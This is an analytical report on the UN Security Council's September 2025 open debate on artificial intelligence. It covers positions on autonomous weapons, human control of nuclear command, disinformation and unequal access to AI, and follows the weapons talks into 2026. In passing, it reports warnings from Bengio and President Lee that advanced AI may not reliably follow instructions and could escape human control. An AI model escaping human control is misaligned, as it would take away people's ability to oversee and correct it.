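# What elected members and other states said in the UN Security Council's September 2025 debate on artificial intelligence

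## The debate and who spoke

On 24, 25 and 26 September 2025 the United Nations Security Council held its first open debate on artificial intelligence. The Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and it can take decisions that all 193 member states must carry out. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each of them can veto a resolution. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly among the members. The Republic of Korea (South Korea), an elected member, held it in September 2025 and made the AI debate the main event of its month.

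The Council's fifteen members do nearly all the talking at most of its public meetings, but in an open debate any other UN member can sign up to speak. Open debates are fairly uncommon. In April 2024, for example, the Council held 29 public meetings, of which 22 were briefings and two were open debates (United Nations, 2024). Outside states take part under rule 37 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which lets the Council invite them into a discussion without giving them a vote.

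Not having a vote made no difference in this debate. The members had no draft resolution before them and voted on nothing in the three days, so neither Fiji's speech nor China's had any formal effect.

States still had reasons to come. Some were seeking election to the Council. Australia's foreign minister mentioned her country's candidacy for 2029–30, and Kyrgyzstan's president mentioned his country's for 2027–28. Latvia had already been elected and promised to carry the subject forward. Others came with grievances. Ukraine's foreign minister spoke about Russia's use of AI in the war, and Malaysia's representative spoke about Israel's use of it in Gaza. Israel's representative complained on the last day that certain delegations had politicised the debate. India criticised Pakistan without naming it, and Pakistan took the floor a second time, as the last speaker, to answer. An open debate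 is also one of the few ways small states can address the Council. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, began by remarking that his "tiny city state" was obviously not a member, and then set out three tasks for the Council. Nine months earlier, in the United Nations' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the members had promised more dialogue with outsiders.

### The speakers

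Korea scheduled the debate for the week when heads of state and government gather in New York for the General Assembly, and it drew unusually senior representatives. Nine of the ten elected members sent a minister or someone more senior.

| Elected member | Speaker | Office | Council term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republic of Korea | Lee Jae Myung | President | 2024–25 |
| Somalia | Hassan Sheikh Mohamud | President | 2025–26 |
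| Slovenia | Nataša Pirc Musar | President | 2024–25 |
| Greece | Kyriakos Mitsotakis | Prime minister | 2025–26 |
| Algeria | Ahmed Attaf | Foreign minister | 2024–25 |
| Guyana | Hugh Hilton Todd | Foreign minister | 2024–25 |
| Panama | Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez | Foreign minister | 2025–26 |
| Sierra Leone | Timothy Musa Kabba | Foreign minister | 2024–25 |
| Pakistan | Khawaja Muhammad Asif | Defence minister | 2025–26 |
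| Denmark | A representative | Diplomat | 2025–26 |

None of the permanent members sent a head of state or government. The United Kingdom sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and China sent an executive vice-minister of foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, spoke for the United States, and diplomats spoke for Russia and France.

Three briefers opened the meeting. Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that reliably follows instructions. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued for smaller and cheaper systems that more countries could build.

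The UN counts the whole debate as one meeting, the Council's 10,005th, held in three sittings. The first began at 3 p.m. on 24 September and ran for just over three hours. The machine transcripts in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) list 26 states as speaking that afternoon: the fifteen Council members and then eleven others, including the presidents of Poland and Portugal and the prime ministers of Fiji and the Netherlands. The United Nations transcript of the 25 September sitting lists forty more states, along with António Costa, the president of the European Council (the body of EU leaders), an archbishop for the Holy See, and the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The last ten states spoke on the morning of 26 September, followed by the police organisation Interpol.

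Seventy-six member states spoke, 61 of them from outside the Council, along with four other speakers. Iceland's foreign minister also spoke for Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland, three of which did not speak separately, so the debate covers the positions of 79 states, about two in five UN members. Korea had asked everyone to keep to three minutes. The second sitting lasted three hours and seven minutes according to the UN video record, or more than four minutes for each of its 43 speakers.

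These 76 states chose to speak, so they are not a representative sample of the world. Twenty-six were European, not counting Türkiye and the Caucasus. Only nine of the UN's 54 African members spoke, and three of those nine were already on the Council. South Africa, Nigeria and Iran did not speak. A tally of how many speakers backed a proposal therefore reflects who signed up as well as how popular the proposal is.

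### What Korea asked them to discuss

Korea's ambassador to the UN, Jihoon Cha (2025), in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, circulated a concept note five days before the debate. A concept note is the paper in which a presidency tells speakers what it would like them to address. This one, document S/2025/593, describes AI as the ultimate "dual-use" technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. AI could help with peacekeeping, with early warning of conflict and with watching for the spread of dangerous weapons. People could also use it to spread disinformation, attack computer networks or design new weapons of mass destruction. Cha then put four questions:

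- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end?
- How can the Council help ensure that AI is used responsibly and lawfully, and put it to work in peace processes, conflict prevention, peace operations, recovery after war and early warning?
- Which risks from misuse are the most urgent, and what can the Council do about them with the tools and mandates it has?
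- How can the Council reinforce the work on AI already under way in the UN and elsewhere?

Three of the four assume that the Council has a part to play. Cha argued that it does because some risks to peace cut across subjects and fall outside every other UN process, so the Council could at least draw attention to them. But Russia doubted that AI in general belonged before the Council at all, and the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, had anticipated this split in *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day before the debate. It wrote that most members agreed on AI's possible benefits and harms but disagreed about the Council's role.

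The Council had already held two briefings on AI, the first convened by the United Kingdom on 18 July 2023 and the second by the United States on 19 December 2024. In April 2025 Greece, France and Korea held an "Arria-formula" meeting on AI, an informal meeting outside the Council's official programme. The list of Council documents on AI in Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) includes no resolutions. Apart from the records of the two briefings, it includes only a presidential statement on science and technology that Switzerland drafted in October 2024. All fifteen members must agree to a presidential statement. In this one they resolved to take scientific developments into account more systematically, as the Swiss speaker reminded the Council on 25 September.

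### Lee Jae Myung's statement

Lee chaired the first sitting and also spoke as Korea's president. He began by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has compared today's AI to a very cute tiger cub. Lee said the cub might grow into a predator that devours us or into a beloved companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He also compared AI to a knife, which can give pleasure when a chef uses it but do harm when a robber does.

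Lee said AI may soon judge and decide for itself as a human does. He said countries that use it well could ease low growth and high prices and improve health, food supply and education. Countries that are unprepared could end up behind a "silicon curtain", a technological divide worse than the Iron Curtain of the Cold War. Belarus's foreign minister used the same image the next day, but he said the West was drawing the curtain on purpose, whereas Lee blamed nobody. Lee thought that if AI does bring humanity down, as many experts warn it could, the likely reason would be a failure to agree on common global norms.

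Lee argued that trying to reverse technical progress, as the Luddites did, was neither possible nor realistic, and that the only wise choice was to "compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind". This was the central point of the speech, but Lee did not say what states should do when these aims conflict, for instance when a safeguard would make a country lose its lead.

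On security, he said armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, logistics and planning, and that it might also serve peace by helping to monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction and get aid to people faster. He warned that AI could escape human control, and that disinformation, terrorism, cyberattacks and an arms race could follow. He said the Council had adapted to terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, and should now reassess the security landscape and look for "new collective responses".

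He did not name one. He proposed no resolution, treaty or reporting duty, and he did not mention autonomous weapons or AI in the command of nuclear forces, which many later speakers put first. As chair, he may have stayed general to keep all five permanent members engaged, but this is a guess.

Lee described Korea's record instead of making proposals. In May 2024 Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where participants adopted a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion. Later that year it hosted a summit on military AI and, with the Netherlands, put forward the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. It had also introduced a resolution on emerging technologies and human rights in the UN Human Rights Council and supported UN work against disinformation aimed at peacekeepers. As the 2025 chair of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, it was promoting a joint AI initiative.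 At home, Lee wanted an "AI universal basic society", in which everyone shares the gains. None of these initiatives creates a legal obligation.

### The processes that speakers kept citing

Speakers repeatedly mentioned the same few forums, usually without explaining them. The oldest is a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. States set up the group in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a result.

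REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and Korea began in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Some speakers also cited a separate political declaration on military AI and autonomy, which the United States launched and states may endorse.

Korea and the Netherlands led Resolution 79/239 through the General Assembly on 24 December 2024. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, applies fully to military uses of AI. In a follow-up report in 2025, Guterres recommended that states open a dedicated process on the subject.

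On 26 August 2025, four weeks before the debate, the General Assembly settled the terms of two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess the evidence in an annual report. Governments discuss that report at the Dialogue, which meets once a year, alternately in Geneva and New York.

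### How far the records can be trusted

Speech-recognition software produced the UN's online transcripts, and the UN warns on each page that they are not official records. They are good enough to establish who spoke and what they broadly argued, but they are not reliable for exact wording, especially where a minister spoke Arabic, Spanish or another language and the software transcribed an interpreter.

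Some of the transcript's errors are harmless. The software replaced the first name of the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, with asterisks, and a moment later had the chair thanking "Mr. Suu Kyi". Other errors would mislead even a careful reader. The last speaker on 24 September is labelled as Lithuania's, but he cites a report by Liechtenstein and was speaking for Liechtenstein. Lithuania spoke the next day, so a count based on the labels includes Lithuania twice, omits Liechtenstein and gives a total of 75. In the transcript of Sierra Leone's speech, digital skills are essential for "promoting a cemeteries" that could widen the gap between countries. Kabba presumably said something about preventing asymmetries, which is nearly the opposite.

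The UN's press summary of the first day, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, is cleaner but shorter than the transcript, and it also contains errors. For example, it quotes Kabba on the "novel technology" that carried Africans into slavery, but the transcript has "naval", which is clearly the right word for ships.

A few mistakes may be the speakers' own. Panama's minister placed the American-led declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit, apparently confusing it with the Blueprint. In the transcript, Japan's speaker thanks Yoon Suk-yeol, Lee's predecessor, for convening the debate, and only the recording could show whether he misspoke or the software mistranscribed the name. The official verbatim record (S/PV.10005 and its two resumptions) and any text the government itself published are safer sources for exact wording.

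## Human control over weapons and nuclear command

Guterres asked the Council for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, as Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. Weapons that people do control would stay legal, so the ban's scope would depend on what counts as control. None of the ten elected members explicitly asked for such a treaty. Several speakers from outside the Council did, but none of them repeated his deadline, and France mentioned 2026 only to say that the talks must continue after it.

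| What the speaker wanted | Who wanted it | What it would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ban in international law | Portugal, Ecuador, Costa Rica, Liechtenstein, the Dominican Republic and, more cautiously, Guatemala | States negotiate and ratify new law |
| A moratorium | The Holy See (which also wants a treaty), Maldives | States stop now, before any treaty exists |
| A prohibition, with no treaty named | Pakistan, Panama | States accept a rule but choose its legal form later |
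| Some prohibitions and some regulation | Bulgaria | States sort autonomous weapons into two classes |
| Guidelines first | Thailand | States make voluntary commitments |
| No stigma on the technology | India, Israel | States apply existing law and keep talking |

Ecuador's minister made the broadest request, a binding legal framework for military AI as a whole that would include a ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions by themselves. Costa Rica asked only for negotiations on autonomous weapons as soon as possible. Guatemala's minister said his country took seriously the joint appeal for negotiations by Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, but he stopped short of pledging to join such talks.

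The Holy See (2025) called for an immediate moratorium on the development and use of these weapons. Outsiders can sometimes observe use on a battlefield, but development happens in laboratories and in software, and Archbishop Gallagher did not say who would inspect them. Maldives wanted to suspend autonomous lethal decisions and to put "battlefield black boxes" in weapons, presumably recorders like those in aircraft. Its minister mentioned the recorders in only half a sentence, but few other proposals in the debate would produce evidence of who or what had decided on a strike.

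Panama rejected systems that make lethal decisions without effective human intervention, and wanted oversight at every critical stage. Its minister said that states would otherwise be delegating their legal and moral responsibility to a machine. Pakistan's defence minister said that states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control. The United Nations transcript is garbled here, so it is unclear whether he meant all AI applications or only military ones.

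Bulgaria supported the two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for instance because the user cannot predict what they will hit. The second would restrict the rest, for example by limiting the type of target or the time and area of operation. Thailand called non-binding guidelines a practical first step towards trust. India and Israel both warned against stigmatising technology. India still supported "appropriate" regulation of military AI, provided that states work it out in the established disarmament bodies. Israel urged caution about any constraint, arguing that technology is neutral and might help armies obey the laws of war.

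Nearly every speaker agreed that a human must stay involved, but they differed on how. Costa Rica and the Nordic countries wanted meaningful human control, Denmark and Greece spoke of human oversight, and Türkiye asked for "appropriate human involvement". A commander who approves targets from a computer's list might count as appropriately involved without having meaningful control. Cordula Droege, the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that software can recommend targets so fast, and people trust it so readily, that the commander merely rubber-stamps them.

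Singapore's foreign minister said that in current wars, human fingers are often already off the triggers because there are too many targets to deal with in the time available. If he is right, a strict ban would require armies to give up weapons they are using now, which would be much harder to negotiate than a ban on future weapons.

### How one state can stop a treaty

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW expert group, where a treaty would need consensus at several stages. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* says the group's task was to formulate, by consensus, "elements" of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The result could become a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. The convention's 128 parties must then agree to open negotiations, and agree again to adopt the result.

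A government that doesn't want a treaty can block one without allies or arguments by accepting more talks every year and objecting only when someone proposes to turn them into negotiations. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding measures at the December 2021 review conference, after eight years of work.

The rule has a serious defence. Israel asked in the Council for outcomes everyone could accept, and a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to have the weapons. But the rule also gives those powers no reason to compromise.

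In autumn 2025, 156 states, about four-fifths of the UN's members, supported a General Assembly resolution asking the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By the coalition's count, an earlier resolution had 161 supporters. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to negotiate.

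More states also said they were ready to negotiate on the group's own text. There were 42 in September 2025 and over 70 by August 2026, of which 66 were parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a final report containing a set of elements, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. The states reached consensus by leaving open whether the instrument would be binding.

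That question went to the review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Fifty states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that opposed a timetable, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war.

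Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Panama had rejected autonomous weapons in the Council without asking for a treaty. It was now one of seven countries leading the push to negotiate one within a year, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

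The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle its legal status. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), so they will miss Guterres's deadline. Any state that objects to a binding text in 2028 will be able to block it in the same way.

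### Whether military AI does any good

The main argument against strict rules is that military AI protects people. Ukraine's foreign minister said that it improves his country's air defence, helps equipment withstand Russian jamming and, in recent tests, has helped clear mines. Lithuania gave the most specific example in the debate, a Ukrainian system called Sky Fortress. Acoustic sensors pick up incoming threats, AI identifies them, and the system matches each one with a cost-effective means of shooting it down. Lithuania's speaker said that the system had saved thousands of lives and that AI helps Ukrainian forces tell combatants from civilians.

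Greek Prime Minister Mitsotakis argued from deterrence, saying that "malign actors" were racing ahead, so states that want to keep the peace must also invest in defensive AI, under human oversight. He denied that he was calling for an arms race, but he did not explain how a neighbouring state could tell defensive AI from offensive AI. A neighbour that can't tell them apart will probably invest as well.

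Mexico's deputy foreign minister replied, in effect, that nobody has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that states cannot speak of responsible use while they are unsure how predictable the technology is. For example, biased facial recognition or threat classification may pick out the wrong people. He wanted the Council to support prior legal review of every weapon that uses AI. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Armenia went further and said that states should discuss the benefits only once they have regulation and a common understanding.

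A country under nightly drone attack would find Armenia's order of business hard to accept, and Lithuania's air defence example is a strong one. It is also the easiest case, because a system that shoots down drones seldom has to decide whether a person is a fighter. Mexico disputes a different claim, that AI distinguishes combatants from civilians, and Lithuania's speaker gave no error rates or other figures for it.

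Droege said that promoters of chemical weapons in the First World War presented them as more benign than artillery, and that promoters of blinding lasers in the 1980s called them less lethal than bullets. The Red Cross committee has seen no better outcomes for civilians in today's most technologically advanced wars. That gives governments a reason to ask for evidence before they believe a claim of precision, though it doesn't prove that AI made those wars worse, because nobody can observe the same war fought without it. Sierra Leone's foreign minister had noticed how little evidence there is, and called for a worldwide mapping and risk assessment of military AI. This would help both sides of the argument if armies were willing to share the data.

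Slovenia's president and Pakistan's defence minister both said that AI may make it easier for states to go to war. If so, more precise weapons could spare civilians in each strike and still lead to more deaths overall. Guyana's foreign minister worried more about armed groups, because autonomous weapons are cheap and easy to produce. Morocco proposed a Council resolution on that danger.

### Accusations about current wars

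Ukraine's minister said that what matters is the intent of those who use the technology, and governments that support Ukraine argued similarly. Latvia contrasted self-defence under the UN Charter with an aggressor's arsenal. Bulgaria wanted to preserve a technological edge over those who use AI for malign ends. Most treaty supporters start instead from the principle that the laws of war bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Ukraine's minister also quoted President Zelensky's demand for global rules on AI in weapons, which Zelensky considers as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

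The minister also said, without offering evidence, that Russia might pass its battlefield experience with AI to North Korea or Iran, and that this was "probably already happening". Germany's state secretary cited an August attack on Kyiv, in which Russia used 600 drones and killed 25 civilians, to suggest what drone swarms might do once machine learning reaches its full effect. He did not say that AI had guided the drones. Russia had spoken the day before and did not ask for the floor again, so it did not respond to these remarks during the debate.

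Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that during his country's four-day conflict with India in May 2025, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions and fast, dual-capable cruise missiles against another. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area until they have a target, then dive into it. Dual-capable missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Asif concluded that AI lowers the threshold for using force, leaves less time for diplomacy, and mixes cyberattacks with physical ones in unpredictable ways.

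The weapons Asif named, loitering munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles, are weak support for lessons about AI. A human operator picks the target for many loitering munitions, and Asif did not say how autonomous these were. Dual-capable missiles are dangerous because the defender cannot know whether an incoming warhead is nuclear or conventional, and that was true long before AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) repeated his claim without testing it and left out the cruise missiles. The claim then became that autonomous weapons had been used between nuclear powers for the first time, which Asif's remarks do not establish.

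India's speaker did not discuss the weapons. He said that a country in India's neighbourhood had sponsored cross-border terrorism for decades under the protection of nuclear weapons. He called that country's interest in the future of warfare understandable, but said that responsible conduct applies to all of a state's policy. Pakistan replied at the end of the last sitting, again without naming India. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative called the charge unfounded and accused the other country of state-sponsored terrorism, unprovoked aggression and recklessness under cover of its own nuclear arsenal. Neither side returned to the use of the weapons in May.

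Several states brought up Gaza. Slovenia's president named it in passing, along with Sudan and Ukraine, as a testing ground for new military technology. Brazil's representative cited reports that AI had helped build "target banks" that may have listed hundreds of civilians as legitimate targets. He said that a human must always make the final choice of target, and that a software error does not release the state or the individuals involved from responsibility. Egypt cited the destruction in Gaza as a reason for UN rules on military AI but did not say what part AI had played there. Maldives accused Israel of genocide "at machine speed".

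Malaysia's representative made the longest argument, saying that Israel was testing AI-assisted weapons and surveillance on Palestinians and using them to kill civilians on a larger scale. He demanded immediate action against Israel. He relied on a statement by UN experts from April 2024, a special rapporteur's report from June 2025 and a UN commission of inquiry that has described Israel's campaign as genocide. He said that the experts' reports had "proven" the use of AI. Special rapporteurs and similar experts work independently, and their conclusions are neither court judgments nor decisions of the UN's members. His figures on the growth of Israel's military start-ups and technology exports do not show how the army chose its targets. He also conflated two separate questions, whether the campaign amounts to genocide and how many of the deaths AI contributed to.

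Israel's representative complained of politicisation but answered none of the specific charges. On military AI, he said only that states should use it in line with their legal obligations and that Israel had endorsed the American-led declaration on the subject. He did not deny that Israel uses AI to find targets, and he did not answer Brazil's question about oversight or describe any human check on that use.

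### Nuclear weapons

Guterres also said that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans and not machines must decide on their use. No speaker argued the opposite, but those who discussed the issue were concerned about different dangers.

Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, argued that human judgment has so far held nuclear war back. Leaders have a conscience and must answer for what they do, while AI has no conscience and can't be held accountable. Singapore's minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, focused on what each state believes about its opponent. He said deterrence is a human invention that assumes an adversary with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life. If governments hand strategic decisions to AI, they can no longer assume this, and mutually assured destruction may stop working as a restraint. His argument implies that the harm could begin as soon as one side suspects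 the other has automated its response, even before a machine makes any decision.

Mexico was concerned that AI in nuclear command and control would shorten the time for a decision, making miscalculation more likely. El Salvador added that a faster response leaves less room to de-escalate. A possible counterargument is that AI could give leaders more time by analysing a warning faster than people can, though this depends on whether the analysis is right and what governments do with the time saved.

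Brazil doubted that human control over the decision to launch would be enough. Its representative said that a software error could put millions of lives at risk, and he mentioned early warning systems as well as the authority to launch. Early warning matters for Guterres's principle because a president with sole authority to launch could still start a war by mistake if software wrongly reported an attack.

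Indonesia called AI in nuclear command a real and looming threat, though its minister did not describe how the threat would arise, and said that humans must stay in command. The Holy See objected to nuclear deterrence itself, whose logic it considers fragile and morally troubling, and to which it believes AI adds unknown risks. It was also worried about AI in missile defence and space assets.

Guatemala was one of three states that made proposals. It wanted significant human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems for as long as any state has them, and it also suggested red lines for AI development. Its proposal on nuclear weapons went further than Guterres did, because it would cover the missile, aircraft or submarine after the order to launch. Guatemala's minister did not say how anyone would verify compliance, and a state could hardly prove to others what software its submarines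 run without revealing military secrets.

Costa Rica wanted the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to address AI at their next review conference, in 2026. Under the treaty, most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and the Council's five permanent members, the only nuclear powers the treaty recognises, have promised to pursue disarmament. The proposal would raise AI with those five in a forum they already attend. But review conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Any commitments would also leave out four nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

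Asif, speaking for Pakistan, called for "strategic communication" about how AI and nuclear weapons interact, and for commitments against uses of AI that would tempt a state to strike first. States could do this without a treaty or a consensus of 128 governments. Two rivals could begin by telling each other which parts of their warning and launch systems they have not automated, although neither would have much reason to believe the other. Pakistan's obvious partner is India, whose speaker did not mention the idea.

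## Disinformation and unequal access to AI

Most speakers listed disinformation among the dangers of AI, usually in half a sentence. Penny Wong of Australia, who said more, argued that people used to struggle to tell fact from propaganda and now face a "collapse of truth altogether", because fabricated voices and images are almost indistinguishable from real ones and algorithms amplify them.

Governments spread disinformation long before AI, and the Council does not normally meet to discuss it. In this debate, a few speakers explained how AI-generated disinformation could threaten peace.

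Romania's foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, raised concerns about election interference. In December 2024, her country's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election. According to the United Nations transcript, she said a hostile foreign state had tried to interfere in Romania's democracy with AI-generated content and AI-supported social media campaigns that only looked spontaneous. She added that Moldova, which was to vote three days later, faced the same risks. She did not name the state or estimate how many voters the campaigns had swayed, which is very hard to measure. Russia's representative, whose government several European speakers accused of spreading disinformation, agreed in general terms that fake content can affect election outcomes.

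Bangladesh's envoy said that his country is the most densely populated in the world, apart from city states, so online disinformation spreads quickly there and has serious consequences offline. He presumably meant riots or mob violence, since crowds gather faster in a densely populated country, even though videos don't reach phones any faster. He said that the problem is hardest to handle when the disinformation comes from abroad, but did not name a country.

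Denmark said disinformation undermines the legitimacy of UN peacekeepers, and Morocco said it threatens their safety as well as their mandates. Peacekeepers depend on local people's tolerance, so a forged video of soldiers committing a crime could endanger a whole base. Somalia's president worried about interference in fragile peace processes, and Guyana's minister said AI had already reduced the chances of some ceasefire agreements, though he gave no example.

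Panama's foreign minister said that extremist groups use AI to radicalise, recruit and raise money. He said they look for vulnerable people on digital platforms and in video games, and automatically spread hate propaganda to them. Interpol said that gangs use AI to impersonate people so they can defraud or sexually blackmail their victims. It also reported one of the debate's few enforcement results, a 2024 operation supported by Korea that took down thousands of online scams across five continents.

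Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said that Poland had over 100,000 confirmed incidents in 2024 and that the attacks on his country come from hostile states, mainly Russia, according to the United Nations transcript. He did not say how many of the incidents involved AI, how many were serious, or how many investigators had traced to Russia. He described AI as a defence, a "shield" on the cyber battlefield. Estonia's minister recalled a large state-backed cyberattack on his country almost 20 years earlier, well before generative AI.

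Droege, of the International Committee of the Red Cross, explained what AI adds, which neither of these examples shows: AI can find and exploit new weaknesses in an enemy's computers, but this also makes an attack more likely to damage civilian infrastructure or the conflict more likely to escalate out of control.

### Remedies for disinformation and cyberattacks

Bangladesh wanted the UN to encourage cooperation between governments and the companies that run online platforms, and to ensure that every member state helps combat disinformation that crosses borders. Its envoy also suggested that states share what they had learned about educating their populations.

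Malta's representative called digital literacy the key tool. According to the United Nations transcript, he complained of "AI slop", generated videos that hijack recommendation algorithms, and of platforms that give AI bots unfettered access. The remedy is an odd match for the problem, because it leaves users to cope with bots that the platforms let in. If Wong is right that fakes are almost indistinguishable from real recordings, users also can't rely on spotting them by eye. They would have to check where a recording came from, and few people will do that for every video they see.

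The Council could more easily start with UN missions, since it already writes their mandates. Morocco and Denmark wanted to use AI to detect hate speech and disinformation. Portugal wanted the Council to give missions the means to confront disinformation campaigns and to produce practical guides on AI in conflicts. Guyana wanted to train peacekeepers to track AI-driven threats. But none of them said how well the detection tools work. Choi, one of the three briefers, had told the Council that leading AI models perform worse in many languages other than English. Missions would often need to detect rumours in those languages.

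Liechtenstein's speaker focused more on punishing cyberattacks. He drew the Council's attention to a report, prepared by his country with a council of advisers, on how the Rome Statute applies to cyber warfare. The statute is the treaty under which the International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. He said states broadly agree that international law governs cyberspace but have not settled how to apply it, especially in holding people accountable for atrocities. This matters to the Council because it can refer situations to the court, even in countries that never joined it.

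A wartime cyberattack that cut the power to a hospital might well be a war crime, but a fake video before an election would not be. Most disinformation falls outside the statute unless it incites genocide or helps someone commit another of the crimes the statute covers. The report is therefore more useful against the worst cyberattacks than against disinformation. Any permanent member could still veto a referral, or the targeted sanctions that Lithuania suggested for those who misuse AI to threaten peace.

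Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that AI is a powerful tool for malicious actors but not the root cause of lost trust. The first remedy she proposed was to protect free expression and independent media. Some other states' requests are hard to reconcile with that protection. Liechtenstein wanted regulation to stop anyone from using AI to spread disinformation, Morocco wanted software to find harmful content, and Bangladesh wanted platforms and governments to work more closely together. None of the three defined disinformation. A government can use the power to label posts false against its critics, and it can use software that searches for lies in bulk to find dissidents. Canada said that authoritarian states already use AI to watch activists and minorities.

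A UN mission that uses a tool to flag rumours and then answers them in public does little harm to free speech. The risk is greater if the mission or the host government asks a platform to take posts down. No speaker proposed a rule for who could make such a request or how the person who wrote the post could appeal.

Russia objected to the Security Council as the venue and wanted states to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in a new permanent UN body on information security, where all members can take part equally in decisions. Brazil also welcomed this body, which it had helped negotiate in a working group that finished in July 2025.

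### Dependence on foreign technology as a security risk

Several African governments were at least as worried about being left out of AI as about being attacked with it. William Kabogo Gitau, Kenya's minister for information, made this case most fully. He said advanced computing power is mostly in the global North, so developing countries supply raw data and talent, earn little from them and remain dependent on foreign technology. Countries without their own experts are then vulnerable to espionage and manipulation, so he described investment in their skills as a matter of shared security, not charity. He wanted developing countries to be "co-authors" of the international rules on AI, not "mere rule takers".

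Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, spoke of "digital colonialism", saying that outsiders often control both the technology and the data of the communities it affects most. He wanted partnerships with the African Union and support for data sovereignty, which roughly means that a country decides who stores and uses its data.

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, cited slave ships and gunpowder as inventions that had brought Africans suffering. The comparison fits his complaint that a few countries and companies hold immense power over everyone else, but it fits less well with his other main complaint, that Africa may miss out on the benefits of AI, because slave ships brought Africans no benefits. Kabba said that a wider gap between rich and poor countries would aggravate the root causes of conflict.

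Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that colonialism had made Africa miss the industrial revolution and that the continent did not intend to miss this one. According to the United Nations press summary, he also rejected "being transformed into a lab rat" for new technologies. In the transcript, he specifies that he meant military and security uses above all. His objection complicates some states' proposals to try out AI in UN missions, because most UN peacekeepers serve in Africa. Rwanda, which supplies many of them, supported using AI in peacekeeping but warned that in a divided world AI might cause more insecurity and widen development gaps.

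Belarus's foreign minister blamed the West for the silicon curtain and said its motive was military advantage. He called the result neocolonialism and supported China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. He gave no examples, and the African speakers did not accuse anyone of planning to exclude them.

These speeches mix two dangers, poverty and foreign control, that call for different remedies. Cheap, useful foreign AI would help a poor country with the first but may worsen the second. The United States offered to export complete American AI systems with which partners could build their own "sovereign" ecosystems, and China promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries. A government that accepted the American offer might get better hospitals and schools, but its supplier could raise prices, withdraw the service or perhaps read the data.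 Kenya's argument would be stronger if Gitau had given an example of a supplier doing one of these things.

### Algeria's figures

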